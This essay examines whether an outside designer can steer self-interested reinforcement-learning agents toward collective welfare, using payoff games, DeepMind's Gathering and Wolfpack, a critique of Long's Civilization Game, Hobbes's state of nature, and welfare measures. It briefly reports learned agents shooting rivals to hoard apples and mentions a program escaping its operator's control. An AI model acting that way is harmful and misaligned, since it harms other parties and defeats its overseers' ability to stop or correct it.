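# Can an outside designer make self-interested learning agents serve the collective good, and what does the state-of-nature picture assume?

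## Self-interested learners, social dilemmas and the outside designer

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. When their interests partly conflict, the programs often settle into behaviour that leaves them all worse off than they could be. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes over-exploitation of shared resources and persistent conflict as typical results when each agent optimises locally. Human groups have the same problem, and one old remedy is to have an outsider set the rules.

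A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it receives. A reward is just a number. The environment returns one after each action, and the program adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) so that actions followed by high numbers become more frequent. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of all the reward that agent $i$ can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After every step it nudges that estimate towards what has just happened. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a rule that makes the new estimate a weighted average of the old one and a target $y_i$ taken from the latest step:

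$$Q_i^{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,y_i, \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $b$ runs over the actions open to the agent there, $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A self-interested agent acts to raise its own reward and gives no weight to the rewards of others. In a learning program, the agent's own reward is written $r_i$. The update formula includes no other agent's reward, so nothing in it favours helping or harming others. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, an undergraduate thesis that applies political philosophy to Q-learning, calls such algorithms self-regarding. Newer methods have steadier estimates and explore better, but as *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) points out,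 they still optimise each agent's own return.

The program maximises whatever number it is given, so it would be a mistake to read a character into this. An agent rewarded for the apples it picks learns to pick apples, but if the programmer counts everybody's apples instead, the same code produces an agent that makes way for a better-placed picker.

### Three dilemmas between two players

A social dilemma is a situation in which mutual cooperation is best for the group but each agent has some reason to defect. The smallest version has two players who each choose once, at the same moment, between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe it: $R$, the reward to each when both cooperate; $P$, the punishment to each when both defect; $T$, the temptation payoff to a player who defects against a cooperator; and $S$, the sucker's payoff to that cooperator. The game is a social dilemma when

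- $R > P$ and $R > S$, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited;
- $2R > T + S$, so that the players could not do better by taking turns at exploiting each other;
- $T > R$ or $P > S$, so that there is some reason to defect.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, call the difference $T - R$ greed and the difference $P - S$ fear. Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the loss it avoids by not being exploited. Both are subtractions, and a program need feel nothing for them to steer its learning. With $R = 3$ and $P = 1$ held fixed, three choices of $T$ and $S$ give the three classic games:

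| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Both defect (P) | Defect against a cooperator (T) | Cooperate against a defector (S) | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

Suppose that the other player cooperates with probability $p$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns $3p$ on average and defecting earns $1 + 3p$, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating still earns $3p$ but defecting earns $1 + p$, so cooperating is better once $p$ exceeds one half, and the players need only confidence in each other. In Chicken, a player does best by doing the opposite of the other player. Cooperating earns $2 + p$ and defecting earns $1 + 2.5p$, so defecting is better only if the other player cooperates more than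 two-thirds of the time.

Baumann and colleagues let pairs of simple learners play these games for 4,000 episodes without intervention. They measured collective welfare as the sum of the two players' rewards, which is the usual measure, though one can also measure how equally the rewards are spread. The highest possible sum is 6. The learners ended at about 2.02 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2.00 in the Stag Hunt, which means both players defected nearly all the time. In Chicken they reached 5.44, close to the 5.5 that results when one player gives way and the other takes advantage, so an outside designer has much less room to raise welfare in that game.

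The Stag Hunt figure depends on where the learners started. Each began by cooperating a quarter of the time, below the one-half threshold above which cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting, and both cooperated less as they learned. By the same arithmetic, a pair that began at three quarters would have reached mutual cooperation without outside help. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such starting point when the agents cannot respond to each other's past moves.

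Building a single agent that always cooperates does not resolve a social dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the same definition of a social dilemma to agents built on language models, explains that other rational agents exploit the unconditional cooperator and raise their welfare at its expense. To survive among such players, an agent has to stop cooperating once it has evidence that the other side does not cooperate.

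### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Outside a payoff table, cooperation is rarely a single action. A fishing crew, for example, cooperates through how much it catches, where and when, over a whole season. Leibo and colleagues, then at DeepMind, modelled this with what they called sequential social dilemmas, games with many steps and changing situations in which cooperation and defection are properties of a whole policy. To test whether a game qualifies, researchers choose one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, play them against each other, and use the average long-run rewards as $R$, $P$, $T$ and $S$. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four numbers satisfy the conditions above.

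*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) sorts such games into two kinds. In a public goods dilemma, an agent gives up something of its own to provide a benefit that the whole group enjoys, so everyone is tempted to leave the contributing to others. In a commons dilemma, the agents use a shared resource and deplete it.

Gathering, one of the two games that Leibo and colleagues devised, shows how conflict can arise even when agents aren't directly rewarded for it. Two agents move about a small grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back some time after they are picked. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Neither player gains or loses reward from a hit, so the beam is useful only for keeping the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when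 apples were scarce and removals were long, and much less when apples were plentiful and removals were short.

The researchers then used the peaceful policies from the rich worlds as cooperators and the aggressive ones from the poor worlds as defectors, and matched them against each other. When the resulting game was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both greed and fear are reasons to defect. Greed is a reason because an agent left alone gets every apple. Fear is a reason because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone, while two aggressive agents take turns removing each other and so each get some.

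In their other game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey, and both receive a larger reward if both are near when one of them catches it. The matched policies produced all three of the classic games, depending on the size of the group bonus and how near the partner had to be. Although some versions of Wolfpack have the same kind of payoff table as Gathering, larger neural networks made defection more common in Gathering and less common in Wolfpack. The extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour, which was hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more readily in both games, in Gathering probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only afterwards.

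This matters to anyone who sets rules, because a payment that makes cooperation worthwhile in theory does not teach an agent how to cooperate. Cooperativeness comes in degrees, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must choose thresholds to separate the two sets of policies. This is a weakness of the method, because whether a game counts as a dilemma, and which one, depends partly on those thresholds.

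### What an outside designer can change

An external designer is a person, body or program that is outside the group of agents and sets the payments, structure or constraints they face. Gathering can illustrate each of these three kinds of intervention.

*Incentives* work through transfers, which the designer adds to or subtracts from an agent's own reward. In Baumann and colleagues' set-up, an outside program observes the players' actions and gives extra rewards or punishments, so each agent learns from $r_i + r_i^p$, its original reward plus the designer's addition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a penalty of $f$ on every defection lowers both greed and fear from 1 to $1 - f$, so any penalty above 1 removes both reasons to defect. In Gathering, the designer could penalize each shot. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) studies a harder case, in which the party that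 makes the transfers does not control the environment and has to infer what the other agents prefer and how they learn.

*Structure* covers who meets whom, what the agents know and what they can agree to. Without changing what the apples are worth, the designer of Gathering could keep the same two agents together for many games, show each the other's record of shooting, or let them make a binding agreement to divide the orchard.

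*Constraints* determine which actions exist. The designer removes the beam from the game or limits how often it can fire. Baumann and colleagues tested payments, but they also name changes to the environment and to the players' set of actions as routes to cooperation. A constraint differs from even a very large fine when agents learn by trial and error. An agent has to fire the beam and be fined before the fine can influence it, so some of the damage is done first. Removing the beam prevents that damage because the agent can never try it.

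Another approach changes the agents' objectives and leaves the rules alone. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave their learners a dislike of unequal outcomes, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives its learners preferences for altruism and fairness. Baumann and colleagues observe that a designer with unlimited funds could make a game fully cooperative by paying every agent the sum of all the others' rewards. In a simulation, such a payment has the same effect on an agent's learning update as rewriting its objective to include those rewards.

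When the agents belong to different people, the designer can again only influence them from outside. Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The operator of a marketplace cannot rewrite its customers' trading programs to make them take other people's interests into account, but it can charge fees, decide what the programs see and block certain orders. It also has to fund whatever it pays out, which a researcher who edits a reward function does not. An experiment in which fair-minded agents cooperate provides little evidence about whether outside rules would work on agents without such preferences, which are the ones a designer should expect to meet.

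### Hobbes's argument for a common power

The best-known case for placing an authority over self-interested parties is Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes starts from people so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a plot or with allies. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Each has grounds to distrust the other, and the most reasonable way to be safe is to strike first. Without a common power to keep them in awe, they are therefore at war, which for Hobbes includes a known readiness to fight as well as the fighting itself. Nobody farms or builds in that condition, since nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. All would be better off if all gave up their claim to take whatever they judged they needed, but anyone who gave it up alone would become prey. Hobbes argues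 that promises are not enough, because it takes fear of a visible power to make people keep them. They must therefore agree to set up a sovereign, whose authority he thinks must be absolute.

This argument starts from the state of nature, in which agents share a world but have no common authority over them. Invasion for gain corresponds to greed in the payoff tables, and invasion for safety corresponds to fear. It is less clear which table fits best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, scholars still dispute whether Hobbes describes a Prisoner's Dilemma at all, or instead people who are short-sighted or whose pride overrules their judgement. Long models the state of nature as a Stag Hunt. The choice matters in practice because in a Stag Hunt the sovereign only has to make people confident that others will cooperate, whereas in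 a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma it has to keep changing the payoff for defection.

Hobbes's sovereign also differs from an external designer because its subjects create it by agreement, whereas the designer of a marketplace or a simulation is there before the agents arrive and does not ask for their consent. Two questions remain. Can such a designer get self-interested learning agents to serve the collective good when it cannot change what they maximise? And is "no designer" a fair starting point for agents like those in Gathering, where somebody chose the reward, set how fast apples grow back and put the beam into the game?

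## Checking whether the agents are in a state of nature

A game like Gathering is designed, and whether that undermines the comparison with Hobbes depends on the purpose of the comparison. Writers use the state of nature as a claim about history, as a way to justify authority, or as a baseline for what happens without institutions.

### History, justification and baseline

Hobbes commits himself to little of the historical claim that people once lived without government and later founded it. He believes the state of nature was "never generally so, over all the world", and he offers only scattered cases: peoples in America (many of whom had governments, contrary to what he supposed), countries that fall into civil war, and kings, who answer to nobody and keep forts, guns and spies on their frontiers. He also asks readers who doubt him why they lock their chests at home when there are laws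 and armed officers to protect them.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume rejected the state of nature as history. He argued that people grow up in families and learn rules there, so their first condition is already social. He thought the state of nature was a philosophers' fiction, like the poets' golden age, but he did not object to reasoning from it as long as nobody took it for fact. The historical claim is false for trained agents, because their makers existed before them.

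The justifying argument does not depend on historical claims. The argument is that people with ordinary interests would find life without a common power so bad that they would have reason to authorise one, and that those who already live under such a power therefore have reason to obey it. In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Moehler (2009) contrasts Hobbes's aim of justifying an absolute sovereign with Hume's aim of explaining how existing institutions came about. Piirimäe (2006) explains that Hobbes hoped to show that only an undivided and absolute sovereign gives security against civil war, which he regarded as a return to the state of nature.

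This argument is hard to apply to software because it depends on subjects authorising a ruler. If a programmer rewards an agent for submitting, its submission is evidence of the reward's effect and gives nobody a right to rule. Agreement among the people the agents act for might give such a right, and those people may themselves have no authority over one another.

The state of nature can serve as a baseline. In his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), Rousseau set the facts aside and described a condition that may never have existed, because he needed it to judge the present one. A designer of rules for learning agents also needs a baseline and can actually produce one, by training the agents without a proposed rule, training them again with it, and comparing the results. It is an advantage here that the agents are artificial, because the designer can repeat the experiment under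 different rules, which is impossible with a historical event such as the English Civil War.

### Locke's and Rousseau's objections to Hobbes

Locke and Rousseau both accepted that people could live without a common authority, but denied that life would then be as Hobbes described it.

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke separates the state of nature from the state of war. War is the use of force without right, and it can break out with or without a government. In the state of nature, people have no common judge, but they can know by reason a law against harming one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. Locke grounds this law in the claim that all people were made by one maker and belong to him, so none of them may destroy another. But the state of nature lacks a settled law that everybody knows, an impartial judge, and often the power to carry out a just sentence,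 and people who judge their own cases favour themselves.

Artificial agents have makers who can try to give them such a law. Suppose that developers have trained their trading programs never to take goods without paying, and that the programs keep to this when nobody is watching. A marketplace operator then faces Locke's problem and has little use for Hobbes's solution. Heavy fines would prevent almost no theft, because the programs would rarely steal anyway, but a clear rule about what counts as payment and a quick way to settle disputes could help a good deal.

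Rousseau objects that Hobbes gave natural people passions that only society produces, such as pride and the wish for more than one needs. Rousseau thinks a solitary human being would want little and would pity others who suffered, and that serious conflict arises later, with property and dependence. This is doubtful as anthropology, and Hume's point about families counts against Rousseau's solitary savage as much as against Hobbes. The objection is still useful to experimenters. Before concluding that a set of agents is quarrelsome by nature, they should check which part of the set-up rewards quarrelling, which in Gathering was largely the supply of apples.

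### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Using the word "autonomous" for both programs and people makes it easy to treat programs as if they were Hobbes's people, though the word describes quite different conditions in each. Long opens his thesis by naming "fully autonomous agents", meaning programs that learn from trial and error, as the goal of artificial intelligence. Two pages later, he describes political philosophy as the study of cooperation among "autonomous, self-interested individuals".

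An agent can be autonomous because nobody steers it while it runs. This is the usual engineering sense, and Long cites a description of multi-agent systems in which no global control applies to the participants. An agent can also be autonomous because nobody gave it its goals, or because no authority can command or punish it. Hobbes's people in the state of nature are autonomous in all three senses. A driverless taxi is autonomous only in the first, since it chooses when to brake, but a company decided what it should optimise and the police can order it off the road.

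Like the taxi, a trained agent can run without steering, but it doesn't set its own goals and isn't free from authority. Training sometimes produces aims that nobody intended. The agents in Gathering, for example, learned to shoot even though hitting earned no reward. But the shooting still came from rewards and surroundings that their makers had set and could change.

A program might also escape its operator's control. The law may still hold the operator responsible, but that would not have satisfied Hobbes, who insists in "Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth", chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, that covenants without the sword are only words. The useful check is therefore whether someone can actually stop, fine or retrain the agent. If nobody can, control has failed, and regaining it is more urgent than finding the right political theory.

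### Testing the assumptions

Hobbes's conclusion rests on other assumptions besides the absence of a ruler. Moehler, in later work on Hobbesian contractarianism (the view that moral rules are those that self-interested people would have reason to accept), states two of them, that agents pursue their own interests and that without social order they are equal enough to threaten each other. Others usually go unstated. The table lists seven assumptions, with a question to test each, and applies them to Gathering and to a marketplace where customers' programs trade.

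| Assumption | Question to ask | Gathering | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcing power | Can anyone stop, fine or remove an agent? | Only the experimenter, who stays out during play | Yes, the operator |
| Interests that precede any maker | Can the rule-setter change what the agents maximise? | Yes | No, only each customer can |
| Self-interest as the ruling motive | Does an agent ever give up reward to help another? | Not for the other's sake | Unknown until somebody tests it |
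| Rough equality | Can the weakest agent badly hurt the strongest? | Yes, with two hits of the beam | Often not |
| No prior ties or norms | What did the agents learn before they met? | Nothing | Possibly a great deal |
| Separate individuals | Do the agents share code, learning updates or rewards? | Only the code for learning | Perhaps, if customers use the same model |
| A game nobody can change | Who can alter the surroundings and the available actions? | The experimenter | The operator, in part |

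Hobbes allows that people have a maker. His Introduction compares the heart to a spring and the nerves to strings, and credits an "Artificer" with the design. A legislator cannot have the Artificer change human desires, but the researcher who trains both agents in Gathering can change the agents' interests by editing a line of code. The marketplace operator is in the legislator's position because it cannot rewrite its customers' programs. Whether an agent's interests are fixed therefore depends on the designer, and anyone who describes agents as self-interested by nature should say which designer they have in mind.

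An operator may also be able to change the agents' surroundings, whereas Hobbes's people cannot end scarcity or make their bodies harder to injure. For example, a designer who can add apples to Gathering may not need a sovereign.

A learning agent's self-interest is also narrower than the self-interest Hobbes describes. He names three causes of quarrel: competition, distrust and glory. Glory makes people fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". A program rewarded for the apples it collects learns to protect its reputation only if a reputation brings apples. Rewarding it for having more apples than its rival creates something close to glory.

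The bees and ants of chapter 17 are at the other extreme. They live together without government because their common good is the same as their private good. Hobbes adds that they do not compete for honour, see no fault in how others run their common business, and cannot use words to make evil look good, as people do. Agents that all receive the group's total reward are like the bees in that their private and common good are the same, although they may still have trouble coordinating. If the agents are language models, they can also use words as people do, unlike the bees.

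For Hobbes, people are equal mostly because even the weak can kill the strong, which gives the strong a reason to accept a common power. If one trading program has a thousand times the capital of the next, this reason may be missing. The more likely outcome is then what Hobbes calls a commonwealth by acquisition, in which the stronger party takes power and the others submit to avoid something worse.

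It is easy to ensure that agents start without ties or norms if they are new Q-learners, whose tables begin with arbitrary numbers. This is much harder with language models, which have learned from human writing about promises, property and fair shares, and so bring many social norms into a simulated state of nature.

Copies of one model raise the question of whether there are several individuals at all. Take the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $T = 4$ and $S = 0$. Let a single policy control both players, so that each cooperates independently with probability $p$. The average payoff per player is

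$$3p^2 + 0\cdot p(1-p) + 4(1-p)p + 1\cdot(1-p)^2 = 1 + 2p$$

which is highest when $p = 1$. A training method that scores the policy by its average result therefore pushes it towards full cooperation, and the dilemma disappears. Copying does not achieve this by itself. If each copy's update treats the other's behaviour as fixed, defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating for every value of $p$, and two identical programs learn to defect against each other. So the check has to cover how the training method assigns credit. Copies that work for different principals also have separate interests, however similar their code.

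Every simulation has some enforcement, because agents cannot break the environment's rules. In Gathering, for example, no agent can walk off the grid or eat the same apple twice. Only the agents' choices among the actions the programmer left open are free of enforcement.

### Prisoner's Dilemma or assurance game

Agents that satisfied all seven assumptions could still be playing different games, and scholars disagree about which one Hobbes had in mind. Moehler lists Rawls, Barry and Gauthier among those who read the state of nature as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and Kavka and Hampton among those who read it as a repeated one. Skyrms and Moehler himself prefer the assurance game, also called the Stag Hunt. Gauthier is hard to place because, as Long observes, he thought the long-run version of the game was in effect an assurance game, although he did not use the name.

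Repeating the game shows how a writer can hold both views. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma above and give each round 90% of the weight of the one before. Each player chooses one of two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect in every later round.

- Two conditional cooperators get 3 in every round, worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ in total.
- Two permanent defectors get 1 in every round, worth 10.
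- When the strategies meet, the defector gets 4 once and 1 afterwards, worth 13, while the conditional cooperator gets 0 once and 1 afterwards, worth 9.

Greed is now $13 - 30 = -17$ and fear is $10 - 9 = 1$, so the choice between the two strategies is a Stag Hunt. Skyrms calls this effect the shadow of the future. It depends on agents being able to remember what the other did and giving the future enough weight. In this example, greed disappears once each round counts more than a third as much as the one before.

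Moehler bases his argument on Hobbes's text. In chapter 14, Hobbes makes the duty to seek peace conditional on some hope of obtaining it, and his second law of nature requires people to give up their right to everything only if others do too. A separate third law requires them to keep their agreements. Moehler concludes that leaving the state of nature is purely a problem of assurance, and that the temptation to cheat becomes a problem only after society exists. In his example, cooperating earns 4 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while defecting earns 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. A player should therefore cooperate only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

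Once there is a sovereign, it must deal with the Foole, Hobbes's name for someone who breaks agreements whenever that seems to their advantage. Moehler supposes that cheating is worth 6 if nobody notices and −2 if the sovereign catches and kills the cheat. With a detection chance of 3/8, cheating is worth $6 \times 5/8 - 2 \times 3/8 = 3$ on average, which is less than the 4 from cooperating. Any detection chance above 1/4 would make cheating worth less than cooperating.

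Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, criticize both readings. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out the people whom Hobbes describes as content to stay within modest bounds, and it makes distrust irrelevant, since defecting is best whatever the other player does. The assurance game leaves out the people who enjoy conquest, whom the literature calls dominators. It also depends on two players choosing simultaneously without communicating, because players who could talk or move in turn would have a good chance of settling on cooperation. And since mutual cooperation is one of its equilibria, it cannot yield Hobbes's conclusion that war must follow.

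That last complaint matters to someone reconstructing Hobbes, who wanted to prove his politics like a theorem. It matters less to a designer, for whom it can be enough to know that war is likely. A designer will find more use in the work Schaefer and Sohn review on mixed populations, in which players do not know what kind of opponent they face. Chung models a population of modest players and dominators, and finds that everyone attacks if there are enough dominators or if the players value their own lives highly enough. Vanderschraaf simulates players with varied preferences who adjust to experience, and finds that even a tiny share of dominators pulls the population into war, but that cooperation is not destabilised when there are none. In Schaefer and Sohn's own model, war occurs even without dominators, because people care how their holdings compare with those of others and are unsure how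 much others care about this.

Vanderschraaf's players are the closest of these to learning agents. His result suggests that a test on identical, well-matched learners is weak evidence about an open market, where one newcomer that profits from exploitation may be enough to disrupt the others.

### Long's Civilization Game

Long's thesis, written at Harvard, is a direct attempt to run Hobbes's argument on Q-learners. He begins with six propositions that he finds in Hobbes:

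1. Only matter and motion exist.
2. Material causes determine every action.
3. No natural morality limits what people may do to preserve themselves.
4. People rationally pursue their own interests.
5. They are fundamentally individuals, prior to any family or society.
6. They are roughly equal in body and mind.

Long argues that each assumption holds for artificial agents. A computer is a physical machine that follows fixed steps, except perhaps when an agent explores at random. An agent has no conscience, maximises its own reward and belongs to no family. Agents that run the same code have equal abilities.

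The claims about matter and causes are true of computers but don't support the argument, because a program that maximises everybody's reward is just as material and determined. The claims about morality and self-interest are true of Long's learners because he built them that way. He says that equality holds only in some systems, and concedes that passions such as vainglory and benevolence have no ready counterpart in a Q-learner. The agents differ most from Hobbes's people in who made them and their world, which none of the six propositions covers.

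In the Civilization Game, four players take turns moving on a grid of 16 squares. A player marks each square it occupies as its own, and on its turn it earns 1 point for every square it holds. Stepping onto another player's land counts as an invasion. The invader gains 10 points and the victim loses 25, though one caption in the thesis swaps these two numbers. The group loses 15 points in each invasion, not counting any change in the points players earn from holding squares.

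Long's environment differs from Hobbes's natural condition even before any sovereign appears. Hobbes says that in the natural condition there is "no mine and thine distinct", and that people have only what they can get and keep. Long's environment maintains a land register and rewards the owner of a square even when the owner is elsewhere. Players also cannot die. An invaded player loses points and a square but can strike back just as effectively on its next turn, so attacking first does not make a player safer. Gathering is closer to Hobbes on this point, since its beam removes a rival for a while.

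To this game Long adds three mechanisms. The first shares learning updates between the players. When player $i$ acts and learns something, every other player $j$ makes the matching change in its own table:

$$Q_j(\tilde{s}_j,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(\tilde{s}_j,a) + \alpha\,y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the learning target from player $i$'s experience and $\tilde{s}_j$ is the situation that $j$ would face in $i$'s place. Long calls this opponent learning awareness and likens it to empathy. It sits badly with his fifth proposition, because players that absorb each other's lessons are not separate individuals in Hobbes's sense. It also gives each table roughly four times as many updates from the same number of moves.

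Long also adds a vote in each round on whether to "defer" to a sovereign. If at least three of the four players defer, all four must stay where they are and farm until the next vote. Hobbes has to explain why anyone would honour the agreement that creates the sovereign before there is a sovereign to enforce it. Long doesn't have to, because the program removes every other action. Hobbes also thought it insufficient for people to accept a common judgement for a limited time, whereas Long's players decide again each round whether to defer.

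After a successful vote, the sovereign gives every player a bonus, including those who voted against. After a failed vote, each player that voted to defer loses 10 points. Long gives the bonus as 10 points in his description of the method and 15 in his results. The discrepancy matters because an invasion also earns 10 points, and a player gets one turn per round. Leaving aside what the captured square earns later, a bonus of 10 equals the gain from an invasion that nobody avenges, while a bonus of 15 exceeds it. At 15, even a player with nothing to fear from the others could do better by deferring, so cooperation could result from the sovereign's reward without any mutual distrust.

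Long ran each kind of player for 250,000 steps in three trials. Players that moved at random lost points throughout. Ordinary Q-learners improved slowly and reached a positive collective score only a few times, while learners with the three mechanisms quickly reached a high score and stayed there. Their invasions fell to zero, but that is because they learned to vote for deferring, and a player cannot invade after a successful vote.

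The experimenter supplied all three mechanisms, and the players only decided how to respond to them. Hobbes says in his Introduction that man is both the material of the commonwealth and its maker, but Long's players are only the material. The sovereign is, in Long's words, "a component of the game environment" rather than a player. It never misses a vote, runs out of money or acts in its own interest, so the experiment cannot show how much power a sovereign should have or what should limit it.

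The comparison with ordinary learners has further problems. Those learners could also vote, and they received the sovereign's reward when a majority deferred, but they could not learn from it because it did not change their tables. Their results therefore do not show what happens without a sovereign. By Long's count, the game has about 67 million possible states, and a run of 250,000 steps can visit at most one in 268 of them. The ordinary learners may have done badly mainly because they were still exploring unfamiliar positions. A successful vote freezes everyone in place, which leaves far fewer situations to learn about. Some of the improvement could come from this and from the extra updates, but Long tested the three mechanisms only together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

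It is also unclear whether the collective score includes the sovereign's bonuses. Long's formula adds up all rewards, but the caption to the results mentions only territory and invasions. If the bonuses count, each successful vote adds 40 or 60 points, whereas farming the entire board yields at most 16 points per round.

Long then asked which classic game the Civilization Game most resembles. He treated the learners with the three mechanisms as cooperators and the ordinary learners as defectors, and matched them in pairs for 100,000 steps. In the run he reports in full, the scaled long-term payoffs were 0.459 each for mutual cooperation and 0.455 each for mutual defection. When a cooperator met a defector, they got 0.426 and 0.446 respectively. Greed was therefore −0.013 and fear 0.029, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Two-thirds of 15 such runs were Stag Hunts, and about a third had positive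 greed.

Long takes this as support for the assurance reading of Hobbes, with the reservation that the state of nature need not always be an assurance game. The evidence is weak. Mutual cooperation beat mutual defection by only 0.004, or less than 1%, although the game was meant to show the misery of life without a sovereign. The "defectors" were players that had failed to learn much, so the comparison is partly between good and bad training. The sovereign's rewards were also still in force. With two players, a majority requires both, so a cooperator that votes to defer would lose 10 points each time the defector does not. Long chose that penalty to reflect the Hobbesian danger of laying down one's arms alone. Some of the fear he measured may therefore be fear he had put in himself, as Rousseau suspected of Hobbes.

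### The state of nature as a control condition

None of this rules out the state-of-nature framing for artificial agents. Its best defence is that it can serve as a baseline. A control condition doesn't have to be natural, and researchers can use it to measure what a designer adds as long as everything else stays the same. Long comes closest to this in a preliminary run, in which four ordinary Q-learners play the game before he introduces the vote or the sovereign. They hardly outperform agents that move at random, and that result is a usable starting point for measuring what his mechanisms contribute, whether or not one accepts Hobbes's account.

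The baseline still has to be specific, because "no designer" means "without this designer's additions". The baseline includes the rewards, the map, the learning method, the length of training and the agents' starting behaviour, and any of these can change the answer. For the Stag Hunt learners that Baumann and colleagues studied, an intervention that produced full cooperation would add about 4 to the joint reward if the agents began mostly defecting, but nothing if they began mostly cooperating. A designer who reports only the first case is taking credit for a gain that depends on the choice of starting point.

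A proper test of the Civilization Game would switch each of the three mechanisms on and off separately, which makes eight combinations. Each combination would get the same number of learning updates, and the score would leave out the sovereign's bonuses. Long leaves the separate tests to later researchers. He also proposes making the sovereign an agent, to find out how poorly it can punish defection before the players go back to invading one another, and having it give bonuses only every few rounds.

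## Choosing the welfare measure and asking whom the designer serves

Comparing runs with and without a rule shows a designer what the rule changes. To call the change an improvement, the designer also needs a welfare measure, a formula that combines the agents' rewards into one score for the group. "Aligned with collective welfare" has no definite meaning until someone chooses that formula, because two reasonable formulas can rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders.

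### Sum, minimum and product

Suppose two agents can end up with rewards of (9, 1) or (4, 4). The sum is higher for the unequal outcome, at 10 against 8. The minimum, which is the reward of the worse-off agent, is higher for the equal outcome, at 4 against 1, and so is the product, at 16 against 9. Pareto optimality doesn't settle the choice. It requires only that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, and each outcome is better for one of the agents.

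The scores also depend on arbitrary choices about how to write the rewards. In a game of fixed length, an agent's preferences stay the same if all its rewards are multiplied by 10, or if 10 is added to its total for every outcome. The table shows the scores after each of these changes to the second agent's rewards, with the unequal outcome's score first in every cell.

| Second agent's rewards | Sum | Minimum | Product |
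|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10 against 8 | 1 against 4 | 9 against 16 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 19 against 44 | 9 against 4 | 90 against 160 |
| Raised by 10 | 20 against 18 | 9 against 4 | 99 against 56 |

Multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive constant can reverse how the sum and the minimum rank two outcomes, and adding a constant can reverse how the minimum and the product rank them. A designer who uses the sum therefore assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same whichever agent gets it, and one who uses the minimum assumes that we can tell which agent is worse off. The product needs no common unit, but it needs a meaningful zero for each agent. This is usually what the agent would get without an agreement, which the designer can measure in a baseline run.

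Some comparison of this kind is hard to avoid because of a result Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. He considered rules that combine individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles. He showed that no such rule can do all of the following: work for every combination of individual rankings, rank A above B whenever everybody does, order A and B based only on how individuals order those two, and prevent any single individual from dictating the result.

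Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose one agent ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Arrow's rules use only individuals' rankings of the options. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains even if a rule also uses how strongly each individual prefers A to B, because the individuals' scales still can't be compared. The theorem no longer applies once the rule can compare individuals. The sum of their welfare meets Arrow's other conditions if gains are comparable, and the minimum essentially does if levels are comparable.

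One basis for such comparisons is a result of John Harsanyi's that Binmore (2007) draws on in *The Origins of Fair Play*. Under mild conditions, a person's judgements about whether it is better to be Adam in one situation or Eve in another can be summarized by an exchange rate between Adam's units of utility and Eve's. If one unit for the second agent counts as much as $k$ units for the first, the unequal outcome scores $9 + k$ and the equal one $4 + 4k$, so the equal outcome is better whenever $k$ exceeds 5/3. Designers often use money as the common unit, which amounts to setting $k$ at 1 for rich and poor alike. That may be a fair approximation among trading firms, but it is a poor one among people bidding for medicine.

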